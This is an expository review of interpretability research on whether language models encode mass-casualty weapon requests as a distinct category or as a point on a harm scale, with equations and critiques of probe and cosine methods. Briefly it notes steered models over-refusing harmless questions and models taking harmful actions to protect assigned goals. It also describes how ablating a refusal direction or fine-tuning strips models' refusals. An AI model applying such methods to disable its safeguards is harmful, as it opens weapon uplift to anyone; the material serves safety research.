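# Whether language models represent catastrophic-harm requests as a separate category

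## What a separate category for catastrophic requests would be

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn during safety training to refuse some requests. Many of these involve ordinary harm, meaning harm to property or to one or a few people, such as fraud, harassment or theft. Others are catastrophic-harm requests, which could contribute to mass casualties if fulfilled, such as requests for help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers and legislators often treat catastrophic-harm requests as a separate category with its own rules and tests. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, have not settled whether the models also represent these requests as a separate category.

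A chatbot may use almost the same words to refuse a request for a text message that will trick a stranger out of fifty dollars, a request for help building a bomb at home, and a request for help making a pathogen spread more easily between people. Its replies therefore reveal little about how it told the requests apart. Internally, the pathogen request might produce the same signal of harm as the scam request, only stronger. It might also produce a further signal that the scam request never produces. Or, apart from the strength of the harm signal, the two might differ only in topic, with one about viruses and the other about money.

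If a model has a distinct signal for mass-casualty requests, developers could monitor that signal or train the model to respond more strictly when it appears. If the model has one signal for harm in general, a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) that weakens this signal makes the model less cautious about both scams and pathogens.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back:

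*x*(next layer) = *x* + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part works on one token at a time. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small Google model, each activation has 3,584 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in 3,584-dimensional space.

A direction in that space is a line along which some property of the input may vary. The usual way to find one is to average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless requests, then subtract the second average from the first: *r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless). Another way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation.

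In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) fitted probes to ten prompts per category and point out that, with so few prompts and so many dimensions, any linear classifier will separate the categories perfectly. Even a probe that works on new prompts shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) removed a readable harm signal from the activations of models that take both images and text, and the models still gave safe replies.

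Researchers test what a signal does by changing it. Steering adds a direction *r* to the activations: *x*′ = *x* + α*r*, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction: *x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*r̂*)*r̂*, where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one. If either change affects the model's behaviour in the expected way, and the same change with a random direction does not, *r* probably helps produce that behaviour.

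In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the best-known use of these tools on safety training, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then used a smaller validation set to choose the one that best controlled refusal. Ablating that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

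Later results are less clear-cut. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a replication in which ablating one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, which leaves a good deal of refusal unexplained. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that when models write out their reasoning before answering, the reasoning disrupts simple steering. More important for the present question, Arditi and colleagues averaged harmful instructions from four general collections, so their method can find what requests about scams and bombs share, but not how they differ.

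### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models have a signal for harm separate from the one for refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. The informative cases were the models' mistakes, meaning harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by harm, with accepted harmful requests lying closer to other harmful requests. Activations at the end of the whole input grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so accepted harmful requests lay closer to other accepted requests.

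The difference between the harmful and harmless groups at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, this direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). But steering along either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot show that the two have different functions.

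Zhao and colleagues therefore built a test in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite words. The model is told that a user wants to make a cake, and must answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Without steering, it answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction leaves it at "No". When the user wants to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly" without steering, and subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No".

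One detail of the bomb case is odd. Adding the refusal direction also produces "No", so a model pushed toward refusal ends up denying that a bomb could cause harm. The likeliest reading is that the refusal direction promotes the words models use to decline, whatever those words happen to mean in context. That makes it a shallower thing than a decision to decline, but it supports the main claim that judging and refusing come apart. So does a further result on Zhao and colleagues' project page: after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged. (The harmfulness direction also varied with the kind of harm, more than the refusal direction did.)

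How separate the harm and refusal signals are depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found both directions in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two are close together around layer 12 and furthest apart in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. A study that samples only the middle layers could easily conclude that the model represents harm and refusal as the same thing.

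A model's refusals may use only part of what it represents about harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this in OLMo-3 by copying larger and larger parts of the model's moral representation from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs. The effect on the model's moral judgements grew as more was copied, but the effect on its refusals levelled off at about that of a single harm direction. The causal test covers only one model, and a comparison across model families found that refusal in Llama draws on broader moral content. Still, the result is consistent with a model representing a pandemic as far worse than a scam but not using that difference when it refuses.

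### What counts as catastrophic

Official definitions of catastrophic harm disagree, and they disagree in kind as well as in number. California's frontier AI law, as the legislature's own bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), sets it out, combines a count with a list of acts. To count as a catastrophic risk, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage. In that incident the AI model must also have done one of the following:

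- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature first set its threshold at 100 people, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, lowers it to more than 50 people. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

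Even a single company can use two thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet such laws, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That threshold may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Researchers also choose their own thresholds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether AI helps non-experts plan attacks, required scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties and a weapon of one of the four types.

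A homemade bomb that kills sixty people in a crowd is catastrophic by casualty count but not by weapon type, because conventional explosives are not on the list. One that destroys a mailbox is not catastrophic by either measure. A ricin poisoning may have only one victim, but it qualifies by weapon type because ricin is a biological toxin. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) makes the general point that a harm's category and its severity are independent properties. Likelihood is a further property. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers give a model's answers a single grade that combines the worst harm that could follow with the chance of it happening. Severity in the strict sense is how bad the outcome would be if the request succeeded, regardless of how likely that is.

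A language model isn't given these numbers with a request. If it has a category for catastrophic harm, the boundary may depend on casualties, weapon types, the wording of its developer's rules, or something that matches no official definition.

### Four accounts

The simplest possibility is a graded scale, with one direction in the model's activations representing severity. The scam, the bomb and the pathogen would sit progressively further along it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses such a scale for models' comparisons between harms, with a ten-minute wait for an online service near one end and the deaths of one hundred people near the other. If activations also follow such a scale, a probe that learned severity from theft, fraud and assault should place bioweapon requests above everything in its training data. Ablating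 the direction should weaken the model's response to every kind of harm.

A scale could also have a threshold near the top. The model would still represent severity along one direction, but some later part of the model would respond only above a certain value. Refusals might then become much firmer, or much harder to jailbreak, over a narrow range of severity. This jump should occur at the same severity whatever the subject, so a request about bombing a stadium would be above the threshold, like the pathogen request, while one about bombing a mailbox would be below it. Removing the severity direction would also remove the jump.

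If a model represents catastrophic requests as a separate category, it has a signal for them that severity does not explain. Requests about pathogens, nerve agents and nuclear devices would all activate this signal, even though they share little vocabulary, while a scam would not, however much money was at stake. Ablating the signal should change how the model handles mass-casualty requests but not fraud requests. Steering along it should make the model treat an ordinary request as catastrophic, with effects that extra severity alone does not reproduce. The signal could be a direction or a distinct set of weights that produces or blocks answers to catastrophic requests.

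On the subject-based account, the model has no general category of catastrophe. It has separate signals for subjects such as virology, toxic chemistry and financial deception, and it combines each with a shared signal of harm. Refusal may have a similar structure. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed refusal directions for eleven kinds of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Steering along any of these directions raised refusal rates in much the same way. When they split the activations into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder, they found a core shared by many kinds of refusal, plus parts specific to a subject or style. Some of the eleven kinds covered requests that a model declines because it lacks the ability or information, so the study is not evidence about severity. If harm has the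 same structure, however, harmless virology questions should also activate the virology signal, and ablating that signal should not change how the model responds to requests about nuclear weapons.

A separate category is hard to distinguish from a set of signals for subject matter, because requests for mass-casualty weapons are mostly about biology, chemistry and nuclear physics, while scams are not. A probe that separates the pathogen request from the scam may have learned to detect biology. A clean comparison would keep the subject and wording fixed and change only how many people could be hurt. No published study appears to have compared mass-casualty and ordinary requests this way, so most of the available evidence is indirect.

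Evidence that a model represents harm on a scale in one place would not rule out a separate category in another. Activations at the end of a user's instruction could be graded by severity, while the refusal decision a few tokens later depends on a sharp line between weapons requests and everything else, perhaps because safety training followed written rules that single out weapons. The same model's weights could store hazardous knowledge by subject.

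## How to tell a category from a scale inside a model

Written as equations, the four accounts differ by only a term or two, and those terms determine which measurements could tell the accounts apart. Take the average activation, at one layer and one token position, over many requests that share a subject and a severity. On the graded account it is

mean activation = *b* + *s*·*u* + *t*

Here *b* is a baseline common to all requests, *s* is a number for severity, *u* is the direction along which severity varies, and *t* is the contribution of the subject, such as virology or banking. A pathogen request and a scam request have different values of *s* and *t*, and nothing else separates them. The category account has one more term:

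mean activation = *b* + *s*·*u* + *t* + *c*·*v*

The number *c* equals 1 for catastrophic requests and 0 for all others. The direction *v* is the same for pathogens, nerve agents and nuclear devices.

The threshold account keeps the first equation but puts the jump in the model's response instead. In the subject-based account, the response depends on both *s* and *t*. The direction for harm may also differ partly between subjects, in which case *s*·*u* becomes *s*·(*u* + *w*), with a separate *w* for each subject, such as virology or banking.

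The boundary of catastrophe determines what we can learn from these equations. If the boundary is 50 victims, *c* depends only on *s* and is 1 whenever *s* is high enough. No request can then be very severe without being catastrophic, so we can separate the accounts only by checking whether the change is a smooth rise or a sudden step. The most informative requests for this are those with about 40 and 60 victims. If the boundary follows weapon type, *c* and *s* can vary separately. For example, killing one person with ricin has *c* = 1 at fairly low severity, while driving a truck into a crowd has *c* = 0 at high severity. Nobody knows which boundary a model would use, if it uses one, so a good study would include both comparisons.

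### Tests that separate the accounts

One test is whether severity leaves a jump unexplained. Let *s* be the base-10 logarithm of the number of victims, so that 1, 10 and 1,000 victims have severities of 0, 1 and 3. Keep the subject fixed. Going from 1 victim to 10 adds *u* to the activation. Going from 10 to 1,000 adds 2*u* and, on the category account, *v* as well. Therefore

[*x*(1,000) − *x*(10)] − 2·[*x*(10) − *x*(1)] = *v* on the category account, and 0 on the graded account

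The weak point of this test is its assumption that the model's severity scale is logarithmic. If it isn't, a smooth rise in severity will leave a remainder that looks like a jump. The remainder's direction helps distinguish the two, because a curved scale along a single severity axis leaves a remainder parallel to *u*, while a separate signal should add a component in another direction. If the assumption holds, the same calculation should also give zero for three severities that are all below the boundary.

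The closest existing study concerns numbers, not harm. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested whether six models treat the step from 9 to 10, or from 99 to 100, as larger than the numbers themselves would warrant. Each number appeared in ordinary sentences, such as one reporting how many cases someone had observed. Cacioli measured the distance between the activations for every pair of numbers and compared two formulas:

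- continuous: distance = |log *i* − log *j*|
- with a boundary: distance = |log *i* − log *j*| + 1 if *i* and *j* have different numbers of digits

The formula with a boundary fitted better in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. In a regression that entered log-distance first, the boundary explained a further 5% to 27% of the variation in distance at 10.

At a fake boundary of 15, the continuous formula fit better, as expected. The result at a fake boundary of 150 was less clear, because in one Llama model the boundary term improved the fit by 0.017 (in rank correlation), not much less than the 0.023 at the real boundary of 10. The convincing evidence comes from the boundary at 100, where the improvement was 0.319.

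Cacioli found no jump between cold and hot temperatures, although English has a word for each. The jump appeared where the written form of the number changes, and invented words in a stated order produced only a small jump. Weapons requests also differ in written form because they name pathogens and nerve agents, so a jump at those requests could come from vocabulary. The jump did not depend on the model being able to name the category, since only two of the six models could reliably sort numbers by digit count when asked. It was also nearly the same in Llama before and after chat training. Making the same comparison for harmful requests would show whether safety training had created the category.

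A jump may also have little effect on the model's output. In Llama, pushing activations across the single-digit boundary at layer 5 changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger by 0.621, compared with 0.009 for a random direction. At layer 16, where the jump was much clearer, the change was 0.018.

Another test is whether a probe trained on one subject works on another. Researchers can train a probe to separate catastrophic biological requests from ordinary harmful requests about biology. Because both sets are about biology, the subject term cancels, and the probe learns something close to a mixture of severity (*u*) and category (*v*). It should then work on nuclear requests, but that alone would not support a category, because a probe that had learned only *u* would also transfer. Testing the probe on severe ordinary crimes is more informative, ideally with pairs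 of equal severity, such as one murder with ricin and one with a knife. A probe that had learned only severity should score the two murders alike, unlike one that had learned a category based on weapon type.

The last test is to ablate *v* and check whether only the handling of catastrophic requests changes. A researcher should first subtract the part of *v* that lies along *u*, or the ablation will remove some severity from every request. Setting the component along *v* to its average over ordinary harmful requests, instead of zero, also avoids disturbing the baseline.

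Khindkar and Povarova found the selective effect that this test requires, though for a different pair of categories. In Gemma-2-9B, they ablated 250 sparse autoencoder features associated with harmful requests. Refusals of those requests fell from 100% to 55%, while refusals of questions about the model's hidden instructions stayed at 100%. Ablating 250 features associated with the questions about instructions cut refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. The second result is weaker evidence because most of the lost refusals became evasions and the model disclosed little more. The selectivity also varied with depth, and at layer 31, ablating the features for harmful requests made the model more compliant with both kinds of request.

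| Account | Jump that severity leaves unexplained | Biology-trained probe on nuclear requests | Same probe on severe ordinary crimes | Ablating the extra direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded scale | None | Works | Scores follow severity | Nothing selective |
| Scale with a threshold | None in activations, one in behaviour | Works | Scores follow severity | Nothing selective |
| Separate category | One, in the same direction for every subject | Works | Scores fall short of severity | Changes catastrophic cases only |
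| Subject-based | None shared between subjects | Weakens | Weakens | Changes one subject only |

### Holding the subject fixed

On the category account, the difference between the average bioweapon request and the average fraud request is

(difference in severity)·*u* + *v* + (*t* for biology − *t* for fraud)

A probe can separate the two groups with the last term alone, so it would score just as well if *v* were zero.

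A probe may separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without even detecting their subject. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) used a common set of harmful prompts and a common set of harmless ones, and noticed that the harmful prompts all ended in a full stop while the harmless ones almost never did. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before measuring anything else.

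A direction can also pick up the model's own answer instead of the concept it was meant to capture. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a logic task in which models got "contradiction" items right almost exactly when they output that label. A vector meant to capture correct reasoning therefore captured a preference for one label, which became clear when it was tested on a different rule. Similarly, if a model refuses every bioweapon request but accepts some fraud requests, the difference between the two groups will partly reflect whether the model refused.

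A crossed design deals with much of this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* for instructions to household robots, where harmless words can describe a dangerous act, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. They paired household objects with places to put them, and labelled an instruction unsafe only if a property of the object and a property of the place were dangerous together. Every object and every place appeared in both safe and unsafe instructions. A classifier that counted words scored an AUROC of 0.497, about chance, so individual words did not predict whether an instruction was safe.

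A probe on layer 25 of a small Qwen model scored 0.905, which sounds decisive. But when Wang and colleagues reassigned the safety labels without regard to physics, a probe still scored 0.735, because it could memorise which combinations carried which label. They then tested the probes only on combinations absent from training. The real probe scored 0.718 and the control 0.398. (They chose the layer before imposing this restriction, which probably flatters the 0.718 a little.)

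For catastrophic requests, the equivalent design would test each subject at each level of severity. Requests about infectious disease, toxic chemicals, radiation, explosives and vehicles would all use the same sentence frame. Within each subject, only the phrase for the people at risk would change, from one neighbour to a few dozen people to a whole city. The grammar should also stay fixed, because changing it can shift the severity reading by itself.

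That still leaves a leak, because a probe could learn to detect the word "city". Harmless counterparts would close it. The design would include requests about vaccinating one neighbour and vaccinating a city, and the quantity of interest would be

(harm to a city − harm to a neighbour) − (help for a city − help for a neighbour)

The subtraction removes whatever the model represents about cities and large numbers in general, leaving the effect of scale on harm. A researcher can then check that effect for a jump in each subject.

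### Two directions with one baseline

Many studies compare two kinds of harm by averaging the model's activations for each, subtracting the same average for harmless requests from both, and reporting the cosine between the resulting directions. Because both directions share a baseline, their cosine can be well above 0 even when the two kinds of harm are unrelated, so a high cosine alone doesn't show a common signal.

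Suppose the model does not distinguish bioweapon, fraud and harmless requests at all. Each group's average is then the same true mean plus sampling noise, which we can call *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₀. The two directions are

*r*₁ = *e*₁ − *e*₀ and *r*₂ = *e*₂ − *e*₀

The three noise terms are independent, so their products with one another average out to zero. But *e*₀ is in both directions. If each noise term has an expected squared length of *N*, then *r*₁·*r*₂ has an expected value of *N*, and each direction has an expected squared length of 2*N*. The cosine is therefore about

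*N* / 2*N* = 0.5

The expected cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, even though the directions contain no information about harm. This value depends on the sizes of the groups. If the harmless group is ten times as large as each harmful group and equally varied, its noise is a tenth of theirs and the expected cosine drops to about 0.09. If it is a tenth the size of each harmful group, the expected cosine rises to about 0.91.

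The same problem arises in medical trials that compare several treatments with one control group. The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett's Test* describes a method for making these comparisons, and its simulation, with 30 people in each group, sets the correlation between them at 0.5. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* explains how this correlation misleads people. If every treatment seems to help the same subgroup of patients, readers grow more confident in the effect, although chance variation in the control group is the more likely cause.

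A direction computed from fewer prompts contains more noise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations. For most datasets, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the reference. Some of that agreement arises because the small samples came from the same 500 pairs, but pure noise would have given a cosine of only about 0.45. Noise is therefore usually a modest part of a direction computed from a hundred or more prompts per group, but it may be a large part of one computed from ten.

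More data will not remove a systematic difference between the harmless and harmful prompts. If all the harmless prompts come from one collection and all the harmful ones from another, every harm direction includes the difference between the collections. This makes it hard to interpret the cosines that Joad and colleagues reported between the directions for different kinds of refusal. Their steering experiments are better evidence of what those directions have in common.

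*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) splits two steering vectors into a shared part, half their sum, and a specific part, half their difference. If the vectors have equal length and cosine *k*, the shared part accounts for (1 + *k*)/2 of each vector's squared length. At a cosine of 0.5 this is 75%, so the pure-noise example would look like two kinds of harm that are 75% the same.

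The simplest remedy is to split the harmless prompts in two and use a different half for each direction, which brings the expected cosine of pure noise back to 0. Splitting the harmful prompts as well shows how similar two estimates of the same direction are. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) did this for emotions in a speech model, using separate halves of its ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the speakers they shared. The direction for anger had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise, but only 0.65 with anger from the other half of the speakers, so the 0.60 is weak evidence that the two emotions are distinct. For harmful prompts, the equivalent of a shared speaker is a shared author or template.

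A random-split test checks whether the real groups differ more than arbitrary ones when both are compared with the same baseline. Wang and colleagues had 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, of which 113 were openly harmful in wording and 187 were dangerous only physically. They trained a probe to separate each unsafe group from the same safe instructions, and the angle between the two probes was 76.3°. They then repeated this with 200 random splits of the unsafe instructions into groups of 113 and 187. The angle averaged 60.4°, with a standard deviation of 1.6°, and never reached 76.3°. The average's closeness to 60° may be partly a coincidence, since random groups of unsafe instructions also share a real signal of danger. Either way, 76.3° is a sign of difference, although a researcher who expected unrelated groups to give 90° would have read it as a sign of overlap.

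But this test cannot show what the difference is. The two unsafe groups came from a list of 25 keywords, so they differed in vocabulary by construction. The angle also doesn't show how unevenly the probes transferred. A probe trained on openly harmful instructions caught 19.8% of the physically dangerous ones, while a probe trained on the physically dangerous ones caught 68.1% of the openly harmful ones.

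Training a classifier to separate the two harmful groups directly removes the baseline, because *r*₁ − *r*₂ contains no harmless average. Khindkar and Povarova trained one to separate harmful requests from questions about hidden instructions. On its axis, the harmful requests averaged +81, the questions about instructions −78, and neutral questions +3, so the separation did not come from the neutral prompts. A direct classifier between bioweapons and fraud would still pick up the difference in subject, so it needs the crossed design as much as any other probe.

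### One layer, several harm directions

Even with separate baselines and matched prompts, a direction depends on how a researcher extracts it. Llorente-Saguer summarised each prompt's activations at one layer in two ways, using four small chat models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The first method used the activation at the last token, as Arditi and colleagues did in their work on refusal. The second took the highest value that each number in the activation reached at any token of the prompt. Both methods gave directions that detected harm almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.99, but the two directions were about 73° apart (a cosine of roughly 0.3).

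The two methods' directions were also largely independent in detection. After Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction and fitted a new one, detection from last-token activations fell by 0.19 to 0.40, while detection from the highest values changed by at most 0.02. Each method's harm signal lay mostly along a single direction, which differed between the two methods.

The methods may pick up different things, such as recognising harm while reading and preparing to refuse at the end, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' results. Or they may capture the same thing in two ways. Llorente-Saguer points out that we can't tell which is right from these measurements, and that finding the signal a model actually uses requires steering or a similar causal test.

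An angle of 73° is about as large as the one Wang and colleagues found between two kinds of danger. A bioweapon direction from one paper and a fraud direction from another could therefore look like separate categories only because the papers used different methods to summarise the tokens. Comparing versions of a model requires the same caution, because chat training turned the harm direction by 17° to 39° in three of the model families and by 73° in Gemma 3. If one method fails to find *v*, another might still find it.

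High detection scores do little to show whether a model represents catastrophic-harm requests as a separate category or as points on a scale. Llorente-Saguer also tested a random direction across the 12 models in the main analysis, counting whichever of its two signs worked better. It scored between 0.54 and 0.74, so the baseline for such comparisons is above 0.5.

### A category inside a category

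Catastrophic requests are a kind of harmful request, as mammals are a kind of animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how language models represent such nesting. It builds on the idea that concepts are directions in a model's activations, and gives each concept a length as well. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, then forms the corners of a solid shape. Park, Choe and colleagues tested the theory on more than 900 nested concepts in Gemma and Llama 3.

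For nested concepts, they proved a relationship that the slides for their conference talk state with this example:

ℓ(animal) is perpendicular to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)

where ℓ is the vector for a concept. In other words, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus an extra part at right angles to it. If harm worked the same way, the vector for catastrophic harm would be the vector for harm in general plus a perpendicular part, and that part would be the *v* of the category account. The theory also gives a reason not to dismiss a category because its direction resembles the general harm direction. If the two parts are equally long, the cosine between catastrophic harm and harm in general is about 0.71.

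But perpendicular vectors are easy to find. A LessWrong post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiments with groups of random words and found similar right angles and solid shapes. It also found right angles between joy and sadness, which should point in opposite directions. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the method first transforms the space, which one commenter said pushes vectors further apart.

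One of the paper's authors replied that the plot for joy and sadness had left out an estimate of joy, and that the right angle disappeared when it was included. The author conceded that the first version had too few controls and described new ones. These showed that shuffled words also give right angles when the words for the narrower concept are a subset of the words for the broader one. For simple averages of random vectors, the average of a subset has, in expectation, the same dot product with the overall average as the overall average has with itself, so the difference between the two averages is perpendicular to the overall average. When the group estimated the two concepts from separate words, real words still gave right angles but shuffled words did not.

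Research on harm can easily repeat this mistake. The bioweapon prompts must not be among the prompts that define the general harm direction. If they are, a remainder perpendicular to that direction will appear whether or not the model has a category for catastrophe.

Applying the theory to whole requests also means extending it beyond the cases it was developed for. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that it works on the vectors a model uses to choose its next word. The 2026 paper extends the approach to several layers and to longer names, such as Babe Ruth as an example of a baseball player. A request to make a pathogen more contagious is still much further from a single word than a name is.

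## Directions for different kinds of harm

If a model has a separate signal for catastrophic requests, its direction for weapons should differ from its directions for fraud, hate speech and theft by more than those differ from one another. Several research groups have extracted a direction for each kind of harm and compared them. None isolated requests that could cause mass casualties, so the closest available categories are broad, such as "weapons" or "drugs and weapons". Their results range from one direction for all harm to several that overlap only a little, and much of that variation comes from differences in method.

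### Fifty-five harm types and one dominant direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each type of harm in a published set of questions. The types include racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts of one type from ten harmless prompts, and its weights give a direction. The main results are for each layer's attention output, where the probes worked slightly better than in the residual stream.

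The group then stacked the 55 directions into a matrix and applied a singular value decomposition. This method finds the one direction that best fits the whole set, then the next best at right angles to it, and so on. The share of the first component is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₅₅²)

where each σ² is the amount of squared length, or "energy", that lies along one component. The first component held at least 95% of the energy in every layer except the second-to-last. For 55 directions of equal length, with the same cosine *k* between every pair, the share would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/55. A share of 95% therefore corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95, or an angle of 18°. At first sight, this favours a single scale of harm.

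But the 95% figure can't rule out an exception for weapons. If 54 of the directions were identical and the one for weapons were perpendicular to them, the first component would still hold 54/55 of the energy, or 98%. The decomposition is uncentred (it doesn't subtract the average of the 55 directions first), so it mainly measures what the harm types have in common. To look for an exception, one would subtract the average and examine what is left.

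Shah and colleagues also sorted the directions for different types of harm into clusters and compared the clusters with the broader harm groups in the dataset, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The score averaged 0.0003 across layers and peaked at 0.072, so the differences between directions did not follow these groups. The differences may be mostly noise, because there were only ten prompts per type.

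The 55 directions may share something other than harm. Part of their similarity comes from a shared baseline, because all the probes used the same ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The probes' accuracy averaged 0.90 on held-out data but only 0.65 on prompts from other datasets. The group also used the probes to score the words in 300 passages from another dataset. Nine of the ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", were the same for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19.

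The model may represent harm along more than one direction despite the low rank. After removing each probe's direction from the activations, the group trained new probes, which still averaged 0.87. The new directions also resembled one another, with at least 84% of their energy in one component at every layer. Training a probe finds one direction that works and can leave out others that would work nearly as well, so all 55 similar probes may have missed the same second signal.

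Removing all 55 directions from Llama hardly changed its behaviour. On 100 harmful prompts, the share of safe replies went from 89% to 91%, so Llama's refusals do not seem to depend on these directions.

### Which harms group together

Directions from a smaller experiment were much less alike. It used Llama-2-7B, a chat model from 2023, and five domains of harm, each with its own 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts. The refusal directions, computed with Arditi and colleagues' method, had these cosines:

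| | Cybercrime | Self-harm | Privacy breach | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Cybercrime | | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Self-harm | | | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Privacy breach | | | | 0.76 |

Weapons and cybercrime form one group, and the other three domains form a tighter one. To see how much the members of a group share, treat each direction as a vector of length one made of perpendicular parts. Let *g* be a part common to all five domains, *d* a part common to weapons and cybercrime, and *w* and *c* the parts particular to each:

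weapons = √0.35·*g* + √0.28·*d* + √0.37·*w*

cybercrime = √0.35·*g* + √0.28·*d* + √0.37·*c*

The dot product of the two directions is 0.35 + 0.28 = 0.63, which matches the measured value. Fraud shares only *g* with either of them, so its dot product with each is 0.35. Each of the two directions has a squared length of 1, so the remaining 0.37 is specific to its domain. The cosines among self-harm, privacy and fraud average 0.75, so the same arithmetic gives 0.35 common to all five domains, 0.40 common to these three and 0.25 specific to each.

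It is tempting to read *d* as a signal for dangerous technology, since weapons and cybercrime are the two domains where technical help could hurt many people at once. But another decomposition fits the same cosines. Suppose all five domains share 0.515, and the rest of what they share lies on a single axis, with weapons and cybercrime on one side (√0.115 from the middle) and the other three domains on the other side (√0.235 from it). The cosines are then

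- within the first group: 0.515 + 0.115 = 0.63
- within the second group: 0.515 + 0.235 = 0.75
- between the groups: 0.515 − √(0.115 × 0.235) = 0.35

On this reading, requests about weapons and cybercrime lie towards one end of a scale and have no signal of their own. The scale might be severity, although self-harm, which can be fatal, lies at the same end as fraud. It could equally run from technical requests to personal ones. Cosine similarities alone aren't enough to distinguish between these readings.

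The experiment also included a principal component analysis, in which the first component explained about 57% of the variance. This component is probably the contrast between the two groups rather than a refusal direction common to all five domains. For unit vectors with the cosines above, the first component explains about 57% of the variance if the average is subtracted first, as is standard, which matches the reported figure. It explains about 60% if the average is left in.

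The experiment used only twenty prompts per domain and did not control for differences in subject or wording between the harmful and harmless prompts. In an earlier round, for example, the harmful prompts included a request for homemade explosives and the harmless ones a question about seatbelts. The best layer also varied between 10 and 12, and directions from different layers tend to be less similar. Nobody ablated the weapons direction to check whether the model still refused fraud requests. The grouping is a reason to look for a dangerous-technology signal in newer models, but it isn't evidence that they have one.

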